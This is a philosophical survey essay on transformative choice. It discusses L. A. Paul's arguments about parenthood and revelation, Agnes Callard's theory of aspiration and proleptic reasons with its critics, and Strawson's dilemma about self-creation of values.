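Sarah Moss defends Paul's pessimism in a different way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration of her view, half of all people who give birth report that the experience is miraculous. Suppose that only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural say so. Then a pregnant woman who is going to decline one does not have a 50 percent chance of finding the experience miraculous. If a woman cannot rule out that she will decline, she does not know that her chance is 50 percent.

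Prospective parents have the same problem, but the relevant groups are less obvious. How people respond to parenthood may depend on traits that nobody has identified, or that a person cannot detect in herself beforehand. More data will not help her until she can tell which of the people studied are like her in these traits.

This shows that she may not know the probability, but not that she can't reasonably estimate it. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, warns that doubts about whether other people's experiences apply to oneself can easily turn into general scepticism. Someone who has never been in a shark's jaws could wonder whether she is the rare person who would enjoy it, but nobody takes this seriously. Parenthood is a harder case because parents do differ. The sensible response is to be less confident in the average, as a doctor would be with an unusual patient,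 but still make an estimate.

### Testimony and authenticity

Paul would resist deferring to other people even if the statistics were much better. In her 2015 article, Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy, but decides against having one solely because she has learned that remaining childless will maximise her utility. Anne has always thought that a child would make her miserable, but has one because in her world the evidence favours parenthood. Paul finds both decisions bizarre, since each woman ignores her own feelings about how she wants to live. (Studies of what parenthood actually does to people's happiness are a separate matter.)

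A forecast of happiness also leaves out what a person would give up and what they would get in return. Paul imagines a man, blind from birth, who is considering an operation that would let him see. Others can tell him that green will be his favourite colour, but they can't teach him what seeing green is like. If he has the operation, he may lose skills he has built up over a lifetime of blindness, and his relationships with his family may change. Paul thinks people want to know what the new life is like so that they can understand why it is worth these losses and changes.

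Paul therefore holds that a choice has to be *authentic* as well as rational. In her book, this requires the chooser to assign the values herself, by imagining the outcomes from her own point of view. Dougherty and colleagues think this confuses deciding by imagining oneself in each situation with deciding in order to satisfy one's own desires. Both are first-personal, but they see a link to authenticity only in the second. On their reading, Anne has simply changed her mind about what would satisfy her. Friedman makes a similar point about someone who has badly wanted a child, perhaps for as long as she can remember. If she acts on that desire, it is hard to see what is inauthentic about her choice, however the desire arose.

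These replies succeed as long as Anne is only predicting how well parenthood would satisfy her current preferences. If parenthood would give her new preferences, she cannot learn from other parents' satisfaction whether to acquire them. Paul's resistance to testimony is much more persuasive here because Anne has to decide who to become, not because she cannot imagine the result.

Friedman also argues that decision theory does not create the predicament, because it does not usually address where people's preferences came from. The theory allows someone who strongly prefers to have a child to have one, and Paul adds the requirement that she base this preference on an accurate act of imagination. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, likewise stress that Paul's conclusion depends on what she sees as a cultural paradigm of rational decision-making.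 Paul largely agrees. Her target is a popular idea of how thoughtful people should plan their lives, and she says that the case of parenthood need not count as a criticism of decision theory.

### Choosing for or against revelation

Paul's solution is for a prospective parent, who cannot know whether she would enjoy being a parent, to ask instead whether she wants to find out what it is like and who she would become. Paul calls this discovery *revelation*. According to Krister Bykvist (2015), in a review of Paul's book, revelation has value whether the experience turns out to be good or bad. Someone can therefore judge how much she wants it before she has the experience. She can also decline it and keep the life she has.

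Villiger describes a tension between this proposal and Paul's own argument. Suppose that discovery is worth 5 to someone, and that living as a parent could be worth anything from −100 to 100. Paul dismisses other known considerations because the unknown value might outweigh them, but it might outweigh the 5 as well. If the value of discovery lies in how discovering feels, it is also unknown in advance; otherwise, it is one more known consideration, like the wish to pass on one's genes. Discovery is a good reason to try durian, because little is at stake, and a good reason for someone who values discovery above almost everything else. But most prospective parents have a lot at stake and don't value discovery that highly.

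Another objection, from Agnes Callard, is that people who seek revelation for its own sake have no way to value one revelation over another. Someone could discover a new way of living, and a new self, by having a child, joining a cult or serving ten years in prison. Almost everyone would want to distinguish between these, and wanting to find out what they are like does not help them do so.

For the same reason, the proposal gives no guidance when both options are transformative. A woman who must choose between entering a convent and starting a family will learn something profound either way. In her 2019 reply, Paul says that a person in this position must choose to discover one kind of life over another, and that this is a choice about what kind of self to become. But the woman needs some idea of the two selves to choose between them. She can get that idea from nuns and mothers, or from what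 she already admires, but then she is choosing on that basis and not, as Paul proposed, on the basis of revelation.

Choosing for the sake of revelation also neglects other people. A child is entitled to parents who care about more than finding out what parenthood is like, and a spouse is entitled to a partner with better reasons than curiosity. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Paul could call this a moral objection, which would apply equally to anyone who had a child out of self-interest. That is fair, but it doesn't make curiosity a better reason. *Choosing to be changed*, a paper on Paul's proposal, raises the same worry about moral reasons and adds that revelation leaves out a person's practical identity. The paper criticizes revelation as the sole basis for a choice, so it could still be one consideration among several.

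Choosing for the sake of revelation also doesn't require a person to have changing goals when she decides. A fixed-goal model could represent her decision as the choice of someone with a lifelong desire for discovery, just as it could represent a choice based on Sunstein's appeal to welfare.

### What Paul has revised

Paul's article on parenthood was published in a journal in 2015 but was online by 2013, before her book. Its argument covers any new kind of experience, including the taste of Vegemite. Dougherty and colleagues showed that, on this version of the argument, Mary could not rationally decide even whether to go on a first date, because there is some chance that the date will eventually lead to parenthood. Paul has since restricted the argument to high-stakes decisions.

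Villiger reports that Paul, replying to critics in 2015, also made room for testimony by allowing an exception called *reflective replacement*. When science can predict very accurately how good or bad an experience will be, a person may rely on that prediction and still choose authentically. For example, someone can refuse heroin without having tried it. In her 2019 reply, Paul says that people should listen to research on what makes them happy but should not let it decide for them. She also gives a fuller account of refusal, on which someone who declines to become a parent may be choosing to remain who she is, even if she would be happier with a child. This explains why such a person isn't confused about her own interests, but it relies on letting her present preferences decide.

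These revisions date from 2014 to 2019. Paul was still discussing vampires and children in an interview with Ferriss (2025). Her CV from late 2025 lists a book in progress, provisionally titled *Replacing yourself*. It also lists a $1.15 million grant for "The Revelation Project", which runs until 2027 and is about how people find meaning in nonreligious transformative experiences.

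## Callard on aspiration and the reasons of someone learning to value

Ullmann-Margalit and Paul both imagine a person who must choose between the life she has and one she cannot yet judge. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thinks people seldom come to love something by choosing to. In her book *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who spend months or years learning to care about music, medicine or children. She argues that their efforts are rational and philosophers have overlooked the kind of reason behind them.

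### Two students in a music class

Callard's main example is a music appreciation class with two students, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without learning what is good about music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would reject any method of getting one that did not also help her appreciate music. She is trying to love music for its own sake but does not love it yet. She makes herself sit through symphonies, promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, and daydreams about making an entrance at a concert hall. Someone who already loved music would need none of this. When Jane tries to explain what she hopes to get out of the class, her answer does not satisfy her.

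If the teacher offered everyone an A and cancelled the lessons, Brad would be delighted and Jane would feel cheated. An observer who saw only the chocolate and the homework might miss this difference.

The class would be hard to make sense of without students like Jane. People who already love music don't need the class, and people who come only for the grade disappoint the teacher.

Callard contrasts Jane's aspiration with self-cultivation, which she illustrates with a change of her own. She was a vegetarian when she visited her extended family in Hungary, who always cooked her dishes with meat. She decided that refusing them made her a bad guest, so she started eating meat. She also tried to change her tastes, because she thought that a good guest enjoys what she is offered. She valued hospitality throughout, and made all the other changes for its sake. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*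 (Wolfson 2024) cites another example from Callard's book, in which someone who wants to protect her health joins a gym in the hope of learning to love exercise. Unlike Jane, Callard and the gym-goer know in advance what they stand to gain, because they already value it.

Whether someone aspires in Callard's sense depends on which value guides the effort, whatever the result. The gym-goer may come to love lifting weights for its own sake, as Schmidtz's academic came to love writing, but neither aspired in this sense. Callard's theory is needed only where no existing end explains the effort, and Wolfson suspects that such cases are fairly uncommon.

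People can also switch from ambition to aspiration. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard defines *ambition* as the pursuit of a large change whose value a person fully grasps in advance, such as making a million dollars. An ambitious person may start a career thinking she knows what she will get from it, then realise how much she has to learn about the life she has entered, and begin to aspire.

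### A reason with two faces

Callard told Marshall that she knows what she is doing and why when she goes to the shop for milk, but that someone who wants to become a lover of classical music doesn't exactly know what she is doing or why. Callard calls this person's reason *proleptic*, or anticipatory. A person who acts on a *proleptic reason* knows that her grasp of the value behind it is defective. The reason has a *proximate face*, which appeals to the person she is now, and a *distal face*, which reflects the person she is trying to become. The proximate face of Jane's reason is the grade or the chocolate, and its distal face is the value that music has for people who love it.

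Callard insists that Jane has a single reason for listening, unlike someone who walks to the shop for both milk and exercise. If Jane said that she listens because music is valuable, she would be pretending to love it more than she does. If she said that she listens for the grade, she would be giving Brad's reason. And if she had both reasons, she would already love music, and it would be odd for her to take a music appreciation class. On Callard's view, the grade stands in for the value of music until Jane can respond to that value directly. Jane is embarrassed that the grade matters to her and hopes that it eventually won't.

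Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, claims that more familiar kinds of reason cannot do this work. thiagovscoelho (2023), in *Aspiration summary*, a digest of the book, lists seven that she considers. Applied to Jane, they run roughly as follows:

| Familiar reason | What it would be for Jane | Why Callard thinks it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | She has a hazy idea that music is good | A hazy idea would not sustain so much effort |
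| Self-management | She bribes herself to listen | This explains one evening's listening, not an attempt to change what she values |
| Testimony | Her teacher says that music is worth the trouble | She wants to hear its value for herself and to stop relying on the teacher |
| Competition | She wants to outdo her classmates | People usually compete to display an excellence they already have |
| Pretence | She acts as if she enjoyed the symphony | Pretending to enjoy something is different from trying to |
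| Second-order desire | She wants to want music | If she wants this only for the grade, it will not carry her beyond the grade |
| Approximation | She moves by small shifts from what she likes now to music | A string of activities, each with its own reason, does not add up to one pursuit |

The last row matters most for the dispute with Callard's critics. Callard gives the example of someone who goes along for the exercise and stays for the film. This person has a good reason at each moment, but the two reasons are unconnected, and she was never working towards the film. If Jane's progress were like that, it would be a series of lucky accidents.

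Callard thinks each of these motives can support a long effort once Jane treats it as a stand-in for something better, so Jane need not give any of them up. She can compete to become good at something she does not yet understand, or trust her teacher while expecting to need the teacher less eventually. Callard therefore makes a good case that an aspirant has to regard her present motives as provisional, but she does not show that an ordinary motive, when regarded this way, becomes a new kind of reason.

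### Becoming a parent without a leap

The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Aspiration* explains that Ullmann-Margalit and Paul both assume that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change happens on its own. Callard thinks this view makes people seem more ignorant before the decision, and more passive after it, than they are.

By the time a woman decides to try for a baby, her family, friends and teachers have been showing her since childhood what people value about having children. Thomason (2019), in *Review of "Aspiration"*, describes the next stage, in which people imagine parenthood and spend time with children with an eye to what being a parent would be like. So when the woman decides, she already cares about being a parent to some extent. The process continues after the decision. Her doubts may return, and she may still turn back, though turning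 back gets harder over time. Becoming a vampire happens to a person, but Callard says that "we spend a long time becoming mothers and fathers".

Ullmann-Margalit asked whether Old Person or New Person should judge the choice. Callard replies that the woman making it is somewhere between the two. The woman weighs the sacrifices as well as she can, using both the preferences she has and those she is working to acquire. Her weighing will be imperfect, but she does not have to move from one set of preferences to the other all at once.

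Callard supports the account with a case that she thinks Paul gets wrong. A woman wants a child and learns that she cannot have one. On Callard's reading, Paul must say that it would be irrational for the woman to grieve, since she has no idea what she has missed. But if she has spent years learning to value motherhood, she has lost something she had begun to care about. Few people would call such grief irrational, so the case is a good reason to reject Paul's conclusion. It is weaker evidence for proleptic reasons, because the strength of her ordinary desire for a child could also explain the grief.

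Wolfson objects that parenthood still involves a plunge. A babysitter can go home, and many parents report that they changed the instant they met their newborn. Callard can accept this, because someone can spend years preparing for an attachment and still be surprised by its force. But her account covers only people who want the change. The man who feared becoming a boring father also had plenty of time to watch his friends, and what he learned made him dread the preferences he later acquired. He was not aspiring to them, so Callard's answer to Ullmann-Margalit does not apply to him.

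The academic who took a chair abroad also changed gradually and had good reasons at each step, yet she ended up worse off by her original utilities. Callard needs to explain why an aspirant's change is any better justified. She answers that aspirants are learning, because at each step they try to see more clearly something that really is valuable. A person who comes to see it more clearly has made progress, even if her earlier self would not have agreed.

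This answer requires that there be some value for the aspirant to see. Callard accepts this consequence, arguing that nobody can aspire to be a gangster because a gangster's life has no distinctive value for an aspirant to learn. Thomason worries that this moralises the idea of value. In 1975 Lemmy Kilmister, the singer of Motörhead, said his group would be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. We can imagine the band turning up their amplifiers and practising until they could play fast enough, for a good that most people would find hard to recognise.

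Even if Callard is right about gangsters, an aspirant cannot easily apply her standard. A recruit to a destructive cult may also dimly feel that something is precious, admire people who seem to grasp it, and work hard to see what they see. On Callard's view the recruit is not aspiring, but neither he nor Jane can be sure, while still working at it, whether they are aspiring. The theory explains why Jane was right to persist if music is as valuable as she suspected, but it helps her less in deciding whether to trust that suspicion.

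### What college students are after

A sceptic can always say that Jane already liked music a little, so Callard turns from single examples to an institution, the liberal arts college. She argues that its students are neither simply changed by other people nor simply serving values they already have.

Callard accepts the parental model for young children, but thinks it would be false and offensive for her to claim to know better than her college students what a good life is for them. She may know more than they do about what makes a life go well in general, but that does not give her the authority to work out the meaning of their lives for them.

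Callard argues that students go to college partly to find out what there is to want. A teacher of art history or physics tries to help them want something new, or want more strongly something that barely interested them. The *consumer model*, in which students are in charge because they know what they want, leaves this out. Students do shop for classes and review them afterwards, and they or their parents pay a great deal. But an ideal consumer knows what she needs before she enters the shop, buys only that, and is satisfied when it matches what she had in mind.

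In the aspirational model, students direct a process whose goal they do not yet fully understand. Callard recalls a teacher who would listen to her intently and then say only "Another sentence". Each time, Callard panicked, thinking she had nothing left to say, and then found more to say. The teacher neither gave Callard something she had wanted before the class nor told her what to think.

This describes some students convincingly and is a good argument against treating all students as shoppers, but it does not establish how many fit the description. Many enrol to get a job, and Callard would classify them as ambitious. Her consumer is also, by her own admission, "cartoonishly simple". A more realistic one might resemble Wolfson's diner, who orders liver and onions for the first time, without knowing how they taste, because he has always enjoyed trying new food. A student who has always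 enjoyed new ideas could choose courses the same way. She would learn things she could not have asked for while satisfying a desire she already had.

Wolfson also thinks Callard exaggerates how little students know. Callard says a newcomer to chemistry who wants to understand the structure of matter has little more in mind than a toy made of sticks and balls. But chemists use ball-and-stick models themselves, so the newcomer is on the right track.

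Callard similarly argues that aspirants depend on mentors in a special way because they cannot judge their own progress. Wolfson replies that a social climber who studies wine only to impress people also needs an expert to correct him. As an example of aspiration without such dependence, he mentions Paul Pena, a blind blues musician who encountered Tuvan music and taught himself throat singing. These examples seriously weaken the idea that dependence is a mark of aspiration, but Callard can give up that idea and keep her argument about education.

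### Could several ordinary reasons do the same work?

In March 2021, *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published a symposium on the book. It included Katsafanas's review, Richard Kraut's *Critique of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2021), and Paul's *Aspiring to be rational* (2021). Callard's University of Chicago CV (2025) also lists her response to the critics. Katsafanas agrees that people try to acquire new values, but doubts that this raises any special puzzle about reasons.

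Katsafanas uses his own experience of running as an example. He liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge, but throughout every run he wanted to stop. He set out to enjoy the running itself, and in time he came to love it. As he ran more, it became less gruelling, so one of his reasons against it faded. He also discovered pleasures he had not noticed before, such as persisting despite pain. He had enough reason to run at every stage, although the reasons changed. Katsafanas thinks that proleptic reasons are not needed to explain this change, and that Jane's progress has the same explanation.

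Callard argues that a weak desire for music can explain attempts to satisfy that desire but not attempts to deepen it. Katsafanas accepts this about a desire considered by itself, but says that nobody acts on only one desire. For example, his own wish to clear his head gave him a reason to try to like running more.

Callard can fairly reply that running served things Katsafanas already valued, so his early efforts look like self-cultivation, for which she never thought proleptic reasons were necessary. Jane is a harder case for Katsafanas. She does not yet feel the pleasures that will one day give her a reason to listen, so they cannot explain why she would refuse an A without the lessons. But Katsafanas can point to ordinary motives that she has now. Music already seems valuable to her, people she respects love it, and she wants to find out why. Together, these motives explain the refusal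 well.

Callard's argument about the two faces starts from the fact that Jane's motives do not simply add up, and infers that she has a special kind of reason. Katsafanas objects that many ordinary motives combine in this way. A skilled athlete wants opponents who might beat him, but he also wants to win. He could put rocks in his socks if he wanted only difficulty, or play against children if he wanted only victory. His two wishes shape each other, and nobody thinks he needs a new kind of reason.

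This refutes the inference, though Callard could point to a difference between Jane and the athlete. The athlete is content to keep wanting both things, while Jane wants one of her motives to replace the other and would consider it a failure if she still needed chocolate in ten years. Callard deserves credit for describing this distinctive way of relating to one's own motives. But a critic can still say that Jane has an ordinary desire for chocolate and an ordinary wish to outgrow it.

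Katsafanas also denies that Jane's ignorance sets her apart. People understand most of their goals only in part, and theories of action already allow for this. For example, a man who quarrels with a friend about who is at fault knows what he is doing, even if he does not see the jealousy that drives him. Callard could answer that Jane's whole project, unlike the man's, is to understand her goal better. That is true, but Jane can say so herself when she explains that she is taking the class to learn what is good about music. If that adequately explains why she is there, she is less mysterious than Callard suggests.

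The disagreement is clearest in another pair of Callard's music students, Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content with how much she likes it and Anne is not, so only Anne has a reason to take a class. Wolfson thinks Anne's dissatisfaction explains everything, since it is an attitude she has now, like any other, and it moves her to enrol. Callard anticipated this kind of reply in her interview with Marshall, saying that such dissatisfaction "is not just another desire" but an attempt to acquire one. She compares the aspirant to a moving arrow. A list of Anne's desires at successive times leaves out the fact that she is reaching for a new one, just as a list of the arrow's positions at successive instants leaves out the fact that it is moving. Callard also takes this to count against reasons internalism, the view that a person's reasons depend on motives they have or could reach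 from those motives by sound deliberation.

The comparison shows that an account of Anne that recorded only how much she likes music at each moment would leave out something important about her. But physicists describe an arrow by its velocity as well as its position, and they can state both for a single instant. Anne's dissatisfaction can play the role of velocity, as a present fact about her that indicates which way she is heading. Saying that she is making an attempt does not explain why she makes it. The critics have the stronger argument on this point, since Anne's reasons for acting can be ordinary even though she is in a special condition.

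### Desire and pleasure

Wolfson's more basic complaint is that Callard's aspirants do not seem to want the things they aspire to. Callard says they have a partial grasp of a value, but when she argues that they need proleptic reasons, she describes them as acting "in ignorance" and says that this ignorance "runs all the way down". Wolfson thinks that by this point they no longer grasp the value at all. The student is left with only a reason she has, the grade, and a reason she does not have yet, the value of music.

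He tells the story of the music student in two ways to show what is missing. In one version, she hears a piece that baffles and intrigues her. Later she reads a critic who evidently heard much more in it than she did, and she signs up for a class so that she can hear it too. When her enthusiasm flags, she reminds herself of what drew her in. She has a partial grasp of music because she has already taken some pleasure in it, and she can say why she is in the class.

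The other version stays closer to Callard's text. The student believes that music is valuable, gets little or no enjoyment from it, and feels ashamed of this. Wolfson thinks her real motive is dissatisfaction with herself. She has so little interest in music that stamp collecting or snail racing would do as well, if she thought she ought to appreciate them. He says that people do take up projects for this reason, as he has himself, sometimes stopping when he realised he didn't care about any of it. Neither version needs a proleptic reason. He adds that new lovers do not have to stifle yawns and force themselves to pay attention to each other.

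Callard invites this reading by holding that an aspirant's attention belongs partly on herself. She considers a medical student who says she is simply trying to help people. Callard replies that the student knows too little about medicine to aim at that directly, so for now she has to aim to learn what it means to help people as a doctor. Wolfson points out that the student has probably put a plaster on a younger brother's knee or looked after a sick friend, so she knows something about what she wants to do. His stronger reply is that if ignorance of medicine prevented her from aiming to practise it, then ignorance of its value would prevent her from aiming to grasp that value, and she could not aspire at all.

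Callard can answer the charge that she leaves no room for desire. She told Marshall that an aspirant must already have some old desire that points her roughly towards the new one, and that the aspirant is trying to develop "the capacity to take pleasure in something new". Her theory allows that Jane may already have been moved by a symphony. It is also implausible that interest always comes before effort, since some people have to push themselves through months of scales before music gives them much pleasure.

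These concessions create a problem, though, because the more Jane already enjoys music, the more easily her present desires explain what she does, and the less there is for the distal face of her reason to explain. Callard's remarks about Socrates raise a similar problem. Callard, who later wrote a book about the philosophical life, *Open Socrates* (2025), says that her theory owes a lot to the way he turned people towards philosophy. Socrates would start from something a young man already wanted, such as money or power, and try to show him that he really wanted wisdom. Callard concludes that a new desire can be the "fullest expression" of an old one without being a way of satisfying it. But if the young man really wanted wisdom all along, he has discovered what he was after, like the gardener who had always loved slow, quiet work with her hands. It is then hard to say in what sense his end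 is new.

### How many people aspire?

Thomason is more sympathetic than Wolfson, but doubts that people can easily recognise aspiration in themselves or others. Someone who is trying to like yoga may be unable to tell whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. Her friends may wonder whether she wants to be healthy or to look like a healthy person. She may find out later, for example by realising that she was faking it, but she has to decide whether to carry on before then.

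Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether someone aspired. In another of Thomason's examples, a woman exercises early in the morning because she has no other time for it. She starts waking early on other days too, likes having a head start on her work, and learns that her colleagues think of her as a morning person. She had some sense of what was good about early mornings, and she did what someone aspiring to enjoy them would have done, but she never set out to change. If aspiration requires conscious effort, she did not aspire, but if it doesn't, aspiration becomes hard to distinguish from drifting.

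Callard counts some people as aspirants even though they never decided to aspire. She writes that people often find they have for some time been aspiring to be more loving in a relationship. She also says aspiration begins before the aspirant can control it, since other people have to introduce her to the value. Robert Hartman (2019), in a review of *Aspiration*, objects that these early stages do not involve the person's agency at all. Callard could avoid the objection by saying that aspiration starts only when the person begins to work at it, but she would then have to treat the person's initial attraction to the value as something that happened to them.

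This makes it hard to estimate how much of the change in people's values the theory explains. Callard's examples are mostly of people who enrol in courses or enter professions, and Thomason suspects that academics, who tend to plan and reflect on their lives, overestimate how many others do the same. Katsafanas notices that the book's aspirants all have someone to imitate, and that none tries to value something nobody has valued before. The first people to care about a new art or cause had no teacher who already loved it, so any account of how they came to care could not rely on such a teacher.

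## Whether people can be the authors of their new values

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) argues that parents, teachers and lovers usually cannot give someone a new value unless she takes part in the process. A teacher can play symphonies to Jane, for example, but Jane must come to love them herself. Callard calls the learner's part *self-creation*, which means acquiring new values through one's own efforts. The term does not cover changing one's muscles or hair colour.

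### Strawson's dilemma

The best-known argument against self-creation comes from the philosopher Galen Strawson, whose own subject was moral responsibility. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. When people act for reasons, what they do depends on what they are like mentally.
2. To be truly responsible for an action, a person must therefore be truly responsible for being like that.
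3. This requires having chosen to be like that.
4. Nobody can choose this for reasons without already having preferences, values or ideals to choose by.
5. The person must have chosen those as well, using still earlier ones, and so on without end.

Strawson argues that nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything. He means the kind of responsibility that could make it just to torment people in hell or reward them in heaven. He accepts that people can change themselves, though he thinks North Americans tend to exaggerate how much.

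Callard adapts this regress into a dilemma about values. If a person's new value follows from her old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to and has created nothing new. If it doesn't, it came from chance or other people, so the change was not her doing.

A woman might value her health, hate running, and learn that running is the best way to stay healthy. If she got over her hatred, this would be a real change, but her discovery doesn't explain it, because she could have stopped caring about her health instead. Perhaps she valued health more than she hated running, in which case her old values determined the change. If nothing determined it, she took up running on a whim and was lucky in how she turned out.

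Callard accepts that a person who spends years working out what her values imply has made something of herself, but asks where that person got the values she started from. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between staying with his mother and fighting for his country. If he devotes himself to his mother because he already loved her, he acquired that value earlier, and we can ask how he acquired it. Repeating the question eventually leads back to a child too young to create anything.

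On a fixed-goal model, every apparent new end is likewise either a means to an old one or the effect of an outside cause. Callard finds the same two possibilities elsewhere in philosophy. Robert Noggle, for example, contrasts changes that grow out of a person's core attitudes with those that result from injuries or "nefarious brain surgery".

### Approving of oneself and training oneself

Several philosophers have described how people endorse some of their own motives and reject others. Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but rejects the craving. Gary Watson would say that the craving goes against the addict's values, and Christine Korsgaard would say that the addict does not endorse being an addict. Callard agrees that people endorse and reject parts of themselves in this way, but denies that they can acquire values by doing so, because they must already have values to judge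 by.

If a woman who values music, friendship and money asks herself whether money is valuable, she will answer as someone who values it. She can ask instead whether a person who valued only music and friendship should also value money, but she is not that person. Or she can ask what would fit best with everything she values. A feminist might conclude in this way that she ought to value a kind of political activism that does not move her. But she would still not value it. Valuing involves feelings, and people rarely come to feel something just by judging that they should.

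But she could act on her judgement and try to change, which is self-cultivation. Jean Hampton's example is an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens. His parents discouraged him, so he went to MIT, worked in Silicon Valley and made a lot of money on Wall Street before he left for clown school. Callard is struck by how little he had to learn. He needed courage to do what he had always wanted, whereas Jane has to find out what there is to want.

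Other accounts rely on different methods. Michael Smith describes people who reason their way to a more coherent set of desires. Michael Bratman describes policies that people adopt when their values leave several options equally good, and Richard Holton describes resolutions that people refuse to reconsider. Callard thinks such methods work well for giving up smoking. The smoker made the resolution with a clear head, so it deserves authority over a later self who craves a cigarette. But Jane's earlier self knows less about music than her later self does, so she is in no better position to judge it.

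Joseph Raz compares taking up a goal to making a promise, which gives a person a reason she did not have before. Ruth Chang also thinks that people can create reasons by committing themselves. In Raz's example, a father who unwisely promised his son fireworks may now have a duty to provide them. Callard asks why the father promised. If he had a reason, his earlier values explain the new duty. Otherwise, the promise was arbitrary.

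Her case against endorsement is convincing, but her case against self-cultivation is too sweeping. Schmidtz's young academic gained a new final end through self-cultivation, since her career gave her a reason to learn to love writing but did not already include loving it. The dilemma is harder to escape when, as in Jane's case, no existing end seems to provide a reason to acquire the new one.

### The later self as the standard

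Callard thinks that endorsement and self-cultivation both fail because in each the earlier self decides what the later self should be like. In her account, the later self sets the standard. Jane looks up to the music lover she hopes to become and tries to understand her, rather than designing her or approving of her in advance. She hopes that this later self would approve of what she is doing now.

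Self-creation requires the values of the earlier and later selves to be connected, or the change would be random. It also requires the later self to have a value that does not depend on the earlier self's values, or the change would not be new. These requirements conflict only if the earlier self has to be the source of the later self's values, and Callard escapes the dilemma by denying that it does. If Jane's present efforts are to be judged by the values of the person she is trying to become, the two selves are connected and the value is still new.

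Philosophers often compare a person's values to Otto Neurath's boat, which sailors must rebuild at sea, because nobody can step outside all her values to inspect them. Callard accepts this, but observes that the sailors need not replace each plank with one of the same shape. They could gradually turn a rowing boat into a warship, or even an aeroplane, without going ashore.

Callard distinguishes causal priority from normative priority to explain how a person who does not exist yet can guide anyone. Jane's hazy ideas and desires cause her to listen, and the listening causes her to appreciate music later, so the causes still come before their effects. But whether her ideas and desires are good depends on the fuller grasp of music that she is working towards. Similarly, some moral philosophers hold that intentions are good because of the actions they typically produce, and nobody thinks this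 commits them to backward causation, even though the intentions come first.

This avoids the paradox but does not refute Strawson's original argument. He can still ask why Jane, unlike a classmate, was drawn to music and had the patience to persist, and the answer will include her upbringing and her luck. Callard says that she is asking a different question, about how the standards of the two selves are related.

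In *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, Klemick questions whether the kind of authorship that Strawson rules out would be worth having. A self that had chosen all its values would have to start with none, so it would have no basis for choosing anything. Klemick suggests a more modest test, which is to count how many of the things you care about most became important to you without your actions contributing at all. Klemick's own count is zero. Many people would probably get the same result, but someone who drifted into a career also contributed to it, so passing this test shows less than Callard wants to show about Jane.

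### Failing, giving up and ending up elsewhere

Samuel Scheffler and Matt Boyle suggested to Callard a simpler view, on which the value of music, rather than the aspirant's future self, guides her. Music was valuable before Jane enrolled, so this view doesn't need to explain earlier events by later ones. Callard replies that Jane responds to music in odd ways, such as pinching herself to stay awake, which is normally a sign of not appreciating it. The pinching counts as a response to the value of music only because Jane does it so that she can one day listen without pinching. Callard concludes that the explanation must still mention a later stage.

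This reply is less convincing when the person fails. If Jane never comes to love music, no later self exists to set the standard, yet pinching herself made as much sense as it would have if she had succeeded. Someone who walks to a shop for milk has a good reason to go even if the shop turns out to be shut. The later self must therefore be someone Jane is trying to become, whether or not she ever does. But then something has to determine who that person is. If Jane's present idea of a music lover determines it, the earlier self sets the standard again. If the real value of music determines it, Scheffler and Boyle were right.

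Callard cannot treat failure as marginal, because her first major example of an aspirant fails. In Plato's *Symposium*, Alcibiades feels ashamed of his life whenever he listens to Socrates, but then goes back to his old ways. Wolfson suspects that Alcibiades is simply a confused young man who wants incompatible things.

People who give up raise a different problem. White points out in *Backsliding and Bad Faith* that an aspirant may decide that the aim was naive, misguided or not worth the sacrifice. Another may stop out of laziness. Both end up indifferent to music and may regard the lessons as a waste of time. If later selves had authority merely because they came later, both would be right about that. To say that the lazy one missed something, we need a standard that does not depend on how she turned out.

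A person may also come to value something other than what she was trying to value. Jane might still find symphonies dull but become fascinated by how pianos work, and spend the rest of her life restoring them. Callard says that a successful aspirant can look back and say, "This was what I was after all along". Jane could say this about pianos, but the gardener could have said it about bell-ringing. If the claim is true no matter what a person ends up loving, almost anything counts as success. If it is false in Jane's case, she found her new value by accident, despite all her work. It seems fairest to call her a part-author, since she kept looking for something to love in music but did not choose what she found.

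Callard's solution therefore works best when the later self represents a value that exists independently of that self. This reading keeps her most plausible idea, that beginners answer to a standard they do not yet fully grasp, but drops the idea that the standard comes from their future selves.

### Divided against oneself

Most aspirants neither succeed at once nor fail outright. White takes an example from a poem by Samantha King in which the speaker vows to stop apologising when she isn't wrong. If she lapses, it is unclear whether she is still the person she has disowned. White distinguishes how people think of themselves from the outlook that shapes how the world appears to them. The speaker now thinks of herself as someone who stands her ground, but a tense conversation still seems to her to call for an apology.

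Callard calls this kind of division *intrinsic conflict*, which Hartman explains as a conflict at the level of a person's values. Someone choosing between a concert and an early night can usually weigh the two from a single point of view. Jane cannot, because how much the concert matters depends on whether she judges as the person she has been or the person she is trying to become.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict identifies with the wish to stop and regards the craving as alien. Jane can neither identify with her old outlook nor regard it as alien. She is trying to leave it behind, but she still sees the world that way and symphonies still bore her. Some people are also proud of the outlook they are leaving. Callard mentions people who connect their indifference to art with being unpretentious, and adults for whom being child-free means freedom to devote themselves to work, friends or travel.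 They would be giving up something they know is good for something that may not be good.

In *Aspiration*, Callard argues that a person can settle such a conflict only by working to see things differently, not by deliberating or deciding. Frankfurt would have the person endorse one side, but Callard replies, as Hartman reports, that endorsing a desire does not necessarily make it stronger. If an aspirant keeps practising, the conflict may fade.

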